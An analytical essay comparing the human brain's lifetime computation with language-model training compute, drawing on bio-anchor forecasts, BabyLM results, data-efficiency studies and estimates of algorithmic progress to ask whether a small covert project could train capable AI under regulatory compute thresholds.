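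Cotra's genome anchor puts a number on this for the brain. She treated the genome's 7.5 × 10^8 bytes as the settings that a developer must find, and assumed that each trial of a brain-like system lasts about five years on average. With one trial per byte, the cost is

7.5 × 10^8 trials × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Her fuller formula gives 3 × 10^33, or three billion times the compute of one lifetime. This figure is only an illustration. It assumes a finished program as small as a genome, which would fit on a compact disc, and she doubted that researchers would soon design anything that compact.

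Another weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that it covers only the last few million years of evolution's search, and an AI developer doesn't start with a chimpanzee. Other mammals also have a cortex, a cerebellum and the other main parts of the human brain, so those parts evolved long before then. Cotra notes that mice have essentially as many base pairs as people do, so the size of a genome is evidently a poor guide to what the animal can learn.

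So the reply succeeds only if engineers can search with much less computation than evolution did, and there are good reasons to think they can. Natural selection adjusts a genome once per generation. Quintin Pope calculates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain making two adjustments a second would make 1.2 billion in 20 years. Engineers can also stop a bad experiment early, work out why it failed and copy what worked. Cotra herself observed that machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution needed to produce those abilities.

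Byrnes compares the genome to source code, which people write rather than evolve. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he suggests that the details evolution tuned are things like the network's layout and its "hyperparameters", settings such as how fast it learns. But he has accepted that the algorithm might turn out to be a tangle of interacting parts that nobody can understand. Developers would then need an automated search, and the compute this required would be much harder to predict.

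A small genome makes such a tangle less likely but doesn't rule it out. At 40 characters per line, 750 megabytes can hold nearly 19 million lines of code. If only 1% of that matters for learning, that is still a program of about 190,000 lines, which nobody has in a form that programmers can read.

### Teachers, books and a curriculum

A lifetime's total also leaves out other people's work. A thirty-year-old physicist relies on calculus, numerals and a language that earlier generations invented, and on teachers who chose an order in which a child could learn it all. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, and each had used a full 10^24 FLOP, their combined total would be 10^35 FLOP. That is a very loose upper limit on the computation it took to produce culture, since many of those people died young and most discovered nothing that anyone wrote down.

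Much of what a modern adult can do comes from culture. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns is passed on, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that one adjustment in a brain stores at least as much useful information as one generation of natural selection. This is hard to check, but even if the ratio is a thousand times too high, culture is still faster.

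Most of this inheritance is available to AI developers as books, lectures, videos and computer code, which take hardly any computation to copy. Language models already train on this material. An AI can learn from it without repeating the work that produced it, just as a child can learn from a textbook.

Some of what a child receives is harder to copy, such as a teacher who notices a mistake and picks the next exercise to suit, or years of handling real objects. Byrnes thought it highly unlikely that an AI would need tens of thousands of hours in a robot body, which faster chips couldn't shorten. People who grew up in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, and he expected an AI trained on videos, books and simulations to adapt to the real world just as easily. That is a guess, and a project that did need many robots or human tutors would be slower and harder to hide.

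A child also learns in a particular order, one day at a time. To finish in 29 days on a thousand H100s, a training run would have to either give a single learner 32 years of experience at 400 times normal speed or train many copies in parallel and combine what they learned. Present AI systems routinely learn from thousands of games or millions of words at once. Brains can't do this, and nobody knows how well a brain-like algorithm could. Some things also have to be learned before others, as a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra. These constraints affect how long the run would take more than how many FLOP it would need.

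### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that none of these biological totals is of much use. In 1988 Hans Moravec put the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Someone later added up evolution's computation, got about 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off.

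Yudkowsky thinks both made the same mistake. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He expects the same to be true of computation, because how much an AI needs depends on how much its designers know. Evolution worked without any knowledge of design, so the computation it used is one data point about a method that no one will use.

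This is a strong objection to using the brain to predict a date. Barnett's argument doesn't include a date, though, and Yudkowsky accepts the premise it needs. He is confident that people who really understood minds could build one as capable as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently as a long series of quick steps.

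In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but defends the anchors as bounds. Cotra reasoned that by the time one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, someone may well have taken either that route or a cheaper one. An anchor can therefore set an upper bound on the cost without predicting which route people will take.

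Yudkowsky answers that a limit of this kind requires a method that works, and he doubted that a much larger GPT-3 would ever reach human level. This is an objection to the three network anchors, which assume that the methods of 2020 would succeed at a large enough scale, but not to the lifetime anchor, because human brains already reach human level.

Alexander reviewed the dispute again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looked about twenty years too late, mostly because she had expected training methods to improve by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hadn't appeared either. Alexander found that the choice of anchor had made little difference, since Cotra's dates barely move if one keeps only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days.

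The anchors mattered so little because Cotra was forecasting an industry whose budgets grow and methods improve every year, so even a huge difference in required compute changes the forecast dates only modestly. A small covert project can't rely on such growth. A thousand H100s would take a month to perform 10^24 FLOP and 800 million years to perform 10^34.

### Paying for the search once

Let S be the compute needed to find a good learning rule, and L the compute needed to train one system with it. Then N systems cost

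S + N × L

Evolution's S may have been as high as 10^41 FLOP, but each child born since has needed only L, about 10^24 FLOP. The brain is good evidence about L but poor evidence about what S would be for human researchers, who search in a completely different way. The earlier inequality, C* ≤ 10^24 FLOP, therefore applies only to someone who already has a learning rule as good as the brain's, along with the books and other records that people learn from.

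A covert project that had to discover the rule by itself would need compute for S as well as L, and the research could take many times more compute than the final run. But if another laboratory had already found the rule and published it, or failed to keep it secret, the project would need compute only for L. The small genome supports Barnett's side here, because it suggests that the finished rule could fit into less than a gigabyte, which anyone could copy in minutes. It can't show that finding the rule takes little compute.

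## How present AI training compares with human learning

Children learn to talk after hearing far fewer words than any large language model is trained on. This is evidence that the brain uses data efficiently, but not that it uses compute efficiently, because a learner that needs few words may still do a huge amount of computation on each one. The argument about small training runs depends on compute efficiency, since compute thresholds are measured in operations.

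### From words to operations

A language model learns by guessing the next token of a text and then adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its guesses. A guess takes about two FLOP per parameter, one to multiply and one to add, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens × passes × models

Here "passes" is the number of times a model is trained on the same text, and "models" is the number of models the developer trains separately to combine. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these only the "active" parameters count.

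If a better method lets the same model learn as much from a tenth of the tokens in one pass, compute also falls to a tenth. But if the method trains ten such models on the smaller text for ten passes each, compute rises to ten times the original amount.

In a public competition to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s, the data and compute needed have both fallen. The original program took 45 minutes and used 10 billion tokens. Later entries took 3 minutes and used 0.73 billion tokens, according to the project's notes on Trendshift. Because entrants competed on time, they had no reason to use more computation to reduce the amount of text needed.

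### Operations per word

A person meets something like 100 million words while growing up. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, sets its upper limit there, and its organisers Wilcox et al. (2025) call this "human-scale" data. Over twenty years it comes to about 13,700 words a day, or an hour and a half of steady speech. A talkative family or a love of books could supply several times as many, so the figure is only good to an order of magnitude. (Cotra's comparison of GPT-3's training text with 100 lifetimes of reading assumes a much more determined reader.)

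Dividing lifetime compute by this number of words gives

10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^8 words = 10^16 FLOP per word

Training a language model with 10^11 active parameters takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. English has about four tokens for every three words, so this is 8 × 10^11 FLOP per word. On these figures, the brain does about 12,500 times as much computation per word as the model.

Most of what a brain takes in is not language, though. At 150 words a minute, 100 million words fill about a tenth of a person's waking hours up to the age of twenty. The brain spends the rest of the time on tasks such as seeing, moving and handling objects, and it continues most of them during conversation. If a tenth of the brain's computation serves language, the figure falls to 10^15 FLOP per word. If only a hundredth does, it falls to 10^14, still more than a hundred times what the model uses.

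A child's experience beyond words can't simply be left out of the comparison, because seeing a dog helps a child learn the word "dog". Counting everything a child sees and hears as data would make the child look much less data-efficient. Comparing word counts shows how much *text* a learner needs, which is what matters to a developer who trains on text.

Another way to compare the two is to give the model the same compute as the brain. For a fixed amount of compute, the usual rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then train a model with about 9 × 10^10 parameters on 1.8 × 10^12 tokens, or as many words as 14,000 people combined encounter while growing up. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers now often use far more text, up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same compute would train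 a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much text, or 140,000 people's worth of words.

Developers have a commercial reason to train models on so much text. Smaller models cost less to run, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that counting this cost as well as the cost of training shifts the best choice towards smaller models and more text. Some of the difference between models and children therefore reflects the low price of text, and developers could reduce that difference tenfold without any new method.

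### What models learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition tests how much of the remaining difference would disappear if developers had to train on less text. Teams in its "Strict" track may use up to 100 million words, mostly speech addressed to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. A smaller track allows 10 million. In 2024, models trained for more passes over the text tended to do better, which favoured teams with more hardware. Since 2025 the organisers have therefore also limited the total number of words a model may be trained on, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the permitted text.

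Language models can learn grammar from relatively little text. The BLiMP test presents pairs of sentences and checks whether a model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 BabyLM contest did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Large models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), so at least 10,000 times as much text had added little to this ability. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English score on the new edition's leaderboard was 80.75% as of May 2026, while guessing would score 50%.

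Models did much worse in other areas. On a test of elementary knowledge about the world, the text-only models of 2025 scored below 60%, where guessing would again score 50%. They also scored lower than people on a set of language-understanding tasks. A separate study, which won an award at the BabyLM workshop, tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

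The organisers also tried replacing some tests that required extra training with ones that explained the task in a prompt. They gave up because models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn a task from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models develop the internal mechanisms for this only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 20 to 40 people's worth of words. Picking up a new task from a brief explanation is one of the main things that makes people efficient learners. Present models can do it too, but they seem to need training on a lot of text first.

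The gaps are wider for models trained on 10 million words. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list the ten leading entries on the smaller track's leaderboard on 8 September 2026, showing only two of their own. The models scored 67% to 73% on grammar and 36% to 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%. They scored 17% to 29% on tracking objects as someone moved them between boxes. The 2025 version of that test offered five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

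The leading entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that ran its own research programme, from reading the literature to designing and analysing experiments. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem it worked on with a story in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that has learned to associate keys with drawers can predict many ordinary sentences without learning to track the move. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the words near the one the model had to guess, so the model had to look further back. This and related changes raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25, compared with 41.80 for the best outside entry. The method may improve how models use their training text, but the gain is tiny compared with the gap between these models and a child.

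BabyLM models also use very little compute. One baseline in the 2025 Strict track had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the formula above, it took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP to train, nearly a million times less than a human lifetime. One H100 at 40% of peak speed could train it in under an hour. This baseline, a version of the previous year's winning design, scored 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4.

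Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training FLOP and score in either of the contest's text-only tracks. The rules limit words and passes but not FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so a team could use a far larger model. But it would need about 10^14 parameters to use a whole lifetime's compute within the ten passes allowed. The contest results therefore don't show whether the models fall short of children because they have a worse way of learning or because they do so little computation on each word.

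### Spending computation to save text

Other researchers have tested this directly by training models on a small, fixed amount of text with no limit on compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition faded quickly. With enough repetition, the model "overfits", meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

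Kim and colleagues looked for ways past this limit by training models on 200 million tokens of web text and measuring how well the models predicted unseen text. With ordinary settings, extra passes and extra parameters each eventually made predictions worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by greatly strengthening weight decay, which constantly pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With eight passes, a single model of 1.4 billion parameters then did as well as the ordinary method would with 2.09 times as much text.

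Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions saved more text. Each model makes different mistakes, and many cancel out. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched the ordinary method trained on 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's general rule for combined models implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 80 times as much as a single pass by one of them. The paper's headline saving of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size.

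Q Labs, a small research company, pushed this approach further. It runs the *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest to get the best predictions from 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) improved on that result with a way to produce many different models using less compute. They alternated between large and small adjustments to a model of 1.8 billion parameters, and saved a copy after every two passes. The large adjustments pushed the model away from its previous solution, and the small ones let it settle on a new one. After the first few rounds, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the copy before it, a technique called distillation. Finally, they used a small amount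 of text kept out of training to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions. Their largest experiment used five starting points and 480 copies.

The table shows how the total saving across all the models grew with the number of passes. The first two rows are calculations from the paper's reference scores.

| Total passes over the text | Text a standard model would need for the same result | Saving |
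|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 million tokens | 2.3-fold |
| 4 | 400 million tokens | 4-fold |
| 56 | 1 billion tokens | 10-fold |
| 256 | 1.2 billion tokens | 12-fold |
| 960 | 1.29 billion tokens | 12.9-fold |

A single pass saved more than half the text, so some of the improvement comes from better model design rather than repetition. The first four passes gave a fourfold saving. The last 704 passes, nearly three-quarters of the training, raised the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. These savings are larger than those in *Pre-training under infinite compute* partly because they are measured against a weaker baseline. Kim and colleagues compared their models with an ordinary method that they had carefully tuned, including the number of passes.

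At six FLOP per parameter per token, 960 passes come to about 10^21 FLOP. The actual total was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because each token went through ten of the model's thirty layers five times, and because learning from earlier copies of the model required running those copies too. A standard model of the same size would need about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP to read 1.29 billion tokens once. The method therefore used 92% less text but roughly 200 times as much compute.

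This is the closest anyone has come to training a model with a brain's mixture of little text and much computation. The 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, roughly what a person encounters by age fifteen, and the compute is about a three-hundredth of the brain's lifetime figure. The group of models correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, and 81% of another set of science questions. To do as well, a standard model would need about 13 times as much text for the first set and 20 times as much for the second. Heavy computation on a child's share of words therefore helps, but the gains from these methods were running out long before the compute reached the brain's lifetime figure. That suggests the brain's advantage comes more from how it learns, or from everything it takes in besides words, than from how much it computes.

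Kim and colleagues also used a group of eight models to generate text, then trained a single model on that text and the original data. The new model was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model of that size. A developer can therefore save text and still end up with a model that takes little compute to run and is easy to copy, but the developer has to train the group first.

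The researchers also trained a model further on mathematics after it had finished its general training. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Four copies scored 40.4%. With four passes each, those four copies would have processed 64 billion tokens in total, fewer than the single copy did, so the method could have reduced the text needed here without using extra compute. However, part of the gain came from better training settings that the researchers did not apply to the run on 73 billion tokens. The comparison also leaves out the huge amount of text used in the original model's general training.

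For a regulator, the trade-off between text and compute matters more than a saving in either alone. Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some ability by ordinary training, and the results in the table hold at that scale, which nobody has tested. To train on a twelfth of the text, the developer would make 256 passes over it with a model of the same size. That would multiply the compute by at least 21, to more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, making the run easier to detect and more likely to exceed a compute threshold.

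A covert project has little reason to make this trade for general training, because anyone can download trillions of words. It might do so for a subject on which little has been written, or for experimental data that are slow or dangerous to collect. Better data efficiency could therefore make some dangerous abilities accessible to people who lack data, even if it did not reduce the compute needed for training.

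### Laboratories that work on data efficiency

Large developers have their own reason to want methods that learn from less text. Kim and colleagues estimate that text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. Q Labs argues that the supply of text will therefore eventually limit AI more than the supply of chips. A developer who expects to have spare chips but no new text will be willing to use 200 times as much compute to save text, so methods that need less text could leave compute efficiency unchanged.

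Flapping Airplanes, another new laboratory, takes more direct inspiration from the brain. It announced $180 million of initial funding in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*. Its founders told TechCrunch, in the interview *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, that they wanted models to learn from far less data than current ones, and that they would borrow ideas from the brain without being bound by its design. The company's name refers to early inventors who tried to fly by flapping wings, an approach the company compares to today's reliance on scale.

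NeuronFeed's profile describes the company as still secretive about its specific research directions. The company's funding shows that investors think a much more efficient way of learning might exist, but not how much compute it would use. Q Labs has published its methods and code, and its results so far depend on using far more compute. No result from either company suggests that human-level learning will soon fit into 10^24 FLOP.

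### The size of each gap

A language model trained with the brain's lifetime compute processes between 14,000 and 140,000 times as many words as a person encounters while growing up. This range doesn't depend much on the brain's speed. If lifetime compute were a hundred times higher or lower, a model trained with that compute would process ten times as many words or a tenth as many.

The ratio overstates how wasteful models are, because they also learn much more than any one person does. Their training text covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages. For grammar alone, the BabyLM results suggest that the gap is small. For learning a new task from a prompt, the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggests a gap of at least 20 to 40 times, and for general knowledge and reasoning the gap is probably much larger. Practice is harder to compare than reading. AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes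 of StarCraft date from 2019 and are a poor guide to present systems that have already learned a great deal before they start a new task.

The compute gap is smaller and far less certain. It depends directly on the brain's speed, as a run of 10^26 FLOP illustrates:

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Compute of the run compared with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 times as much |
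| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | the same |

These ratios would measure the brain's advantage in compute efficiency only if the model and the person could do the same things. Models trained at this scale are better than most adults at some kinds of work and worse at others, so the real advantage could be larger or smaller. At the highest speed in the table, present training would already be about as compute-efficient as the brain, so matching the brain would not reduce the compute needed for training. At the central estimate, developers would have to cut the compute for such a run a hundredfold, to 10^24 FLOP, to match the brain.

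## How fast training is becoming cheaper

Developers need less compute every year to reproduce existing abilities, which could eventually close the hundredfold gap between a training run of 10^26 FLOP and the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. It is hard to say how soon. Published estimates of the yearly reduction in compute range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because researchers have measured different things.

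### Measuring progress at a fixed ability

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers hold an ability fixed and track the least training compute needed to reach it. If the first model to pass a test took 10^25 FLOP, and another model passes it a year later with 2 × 10^24, the compute needed fell fivefold in a year. This measure includes gains from better data but not from cheaper chips, which lower the price of each operation rather than the number needed.

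The usual reference point is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who used models from 2012 to 2023 and judged ability by how well a model predicts text. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

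That figure is now mostly out of date. Developers have since greatly expanded a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and science problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. A measure based on text prediction does not capture the benefit. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

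Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test scores instead. The difficulty is that tests go out of date. A test hard enough for the models of 2025 would have given every model of 2020 a score near zero, and the best recent models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2020. The researchers therefore placed all models and all tests on one scale, using the formula

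score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88%, and a model one unit less capable scores 12%. Researchers can compare two models that were never run on the same test by using other models that link their tests.

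Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers used this scale to estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test with images, so the compute needed for a particular ability may fall faster or slower than this average.

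### Catching up with the first model

The MIRI analysis examines how quickly other developers can match an ability after someone first reaches it. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and their scores on an index that averages ten widely used benchmarks. For each of twelve levels on the index, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with successively less training compute. Across the twelve levels, the median rate at which the required compute fell was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

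Those twelve rates ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. The highest extrapolates a fall of about 300-fold in under seven months to a full year. One critic thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, and blamed the high average on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had arguably made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model of similar ability would seem much more efficient.

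The author removed both models and repeated the calculation. The average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded that the two models were not the main cause. Other objections remain. Developers increasingly tune models to the popular benchmarks, which makes later models trained with less compute look more capable than they are. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The analysis also leaves out leading commercial models whose training compute outsiders couldn't estimate well. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so the line for that level may start too high and fall too steeply.

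The two sides' final estimates were closer than the title suggests. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. The critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold for the ability level of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The median of 16 is therefore a better summary of the evidence than the 60 in the title.

Matching an existing ability is also easier than reaching it first. Later developers know the ability is achievable and often know roughly how to achieve it. They can use the earlier model to write training material for a smaller one, and the compute someone else spent on the earlier model doesn't appear in their total. The 16-fold rate applies to a project that can learn from more advanced models, but it overstates how fast a project without that help would progress.

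### What Anthropic disclosed

All these estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute the leading developers use. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP gave a first-hand upper limit. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many had taken far less and that people tend to overestimate the figure. Citing another of McCandlish's posts, backslashN noted that the limit also covers the stages after pre-training.

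Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, uses the disclosure to support a broader argument that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the growth in ability over the past few years, and thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

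In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest releases, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The upper limit also gives little indication of how close the other models came to the brain's total. Models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP would both fall under the limit, but they would have used the compute of 90 and 10 brain lifetimes, respectively.

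A small final run also doesn't mean that a developer needs little compute overall. The methods that made the cheap run possible came out of a much larger budget. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the price of $1.40 per chip-hour implied by Barnett's essay, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $97 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending.

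Progress may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predicted text from its own code, measured by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's own measure also fell steeply in 2026, from 0.250 for a model released in April to 0.225 for an unreleased one in November.

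These figures can't simply replace the older rates, because a model's predictions also improve when developers use more compute on it, and METR saw no matching acceleration in measures of what the models can do. But the figures do make it risky to assume that a rate measured up to 2023, or even 2025, still holds.

### From 10^26 to 10^24

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has some particular ability. The time until developers can produce that ability with 10^24 FLOP is

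years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly rate)

| Yearly rate | Basis | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Test scores on a common scale | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The MIRI author considered it 80% likely that the rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold a year. If a 2026 model has a dangerous ability, a thousand H100s could reproduce it with a month of training 6.6 years later at the lowest rate, or 10 months later at the highest, provided that the rate holds until then.

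The table holds ability fixed, so it can't show when an AI that learns like a person will arrive. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can't run a company or found a new branch of science, then a model that matches it with 10^24 FLOP can't either. The calculation applies to human-level AI only once someone has built one, by whatever means. If that took 10^28 FLOP, the fall to 10^24 would take another 8.4 years at threefold a year, or 3.3 years at 16-fold.

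A language model trained with less compute may still need vastly more text than a child to learn something new. It would match the brain's total number of operations without learning the way the brain does.

No such rate can last indefinitely. At 16-fold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train would need only a single operation after 22 years. The brain is evidence that the minimum training compute for human abilities is about 10^24 FLOP or less, but language models might have a higher minimum, and the trend so far doesn't show where it is.

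### Improvements that pay off only in large runs

Another reason for caution is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

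*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looks for such effects among the improvements behind Epoch AI's threefold rate. According to the summary in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), mixture of experts made training about twice as efficient, and five smaller changes together contributed a further factor of less than 1.5, for a total of less than threefold. The five were a new activation function, a different way of normalising signals inside the network, a new way of encoding word positions, a schedule for gradually reducing the size of the adjustments, and better division of text into tokens.

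Almost all the rest of the measured gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token after another, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all present language models. The second was training on about 20 tokens per parameter, which developers adopted in 2022 after years of using models too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

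Byrnes uses a hypothetical case to explain how this can distort a measured rate. In it, the Transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM in the training runs of 2018 and 10N times as efficient in the much larger runs of 2025, and nobody improves the Transformer in between. Epoch AI's method would record a further tenfold gain from algorithmic progress over those seven years, but training a model as good as those of 2018 would take exactly as much compute in 2025 as in 2018.

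Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core algorithm, excluding the Transformer itself, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, as Epoch AI's rate implies, efficiency would have risen about 1,400-fold over seven years. At 30% a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take more than 17 years. But Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and says he is no expert on training language models. His 30% also excludes better data and reinforcement learning, which he considers important but hard to quantify.

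One of his examples shows what a small run has gained from all sources together. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, a program for training small language models, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving roughly as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
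|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes almost nine years. The split is a guess, but it shows how the price can fall much more than the number of operations, and that better data may matter more than better algorithms.

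A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by the standards of 2026, but it uses about three times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and roughly 30,000 times as much as nanochat used. At that scale, the Transformer already has most of its advantage. If the benefit of mixture of experts in Davidson's example grows steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, it would still cut the compute needed threefold at 10^24 FLOP.

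Another of Davidson's examples is less favorable to small runs. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Davidson considers the difference minor, because he is asking whether AI research could accelerate explosively on a fixed stock of chips, and companies probably measure their progress every few months. But a covert project might work at a hundredth of the company's scale. If the gain kept shrinking at the same rate as runs got smaller, the new methods would save no compute at 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

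The numbers are invented, and companies haven't published the measurements that would replace them. Still, a rate measured at the frontier could be roughly right for a run of 10^24 FLOP, or much too high. The estimates of catching up are less affected by this problem because they compare models that developers actually trained. Epoch AI put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, within a factor of four of the brain's total, and that model took the least compute to train of any at its level of ability at the time. So some recent progress has clearly reached runs of about this size.

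Scale dependence also makes it harder for a small project to discover improvements. Byrnes suggests that developers overlooked the right balance of parameters and text until 2022 because the mistake mattered little in smaller runs and finding the balance required many very large ones. A project with a thousand chips could easily apply such a rule if someone else had published it, but could hardly have found it alone.

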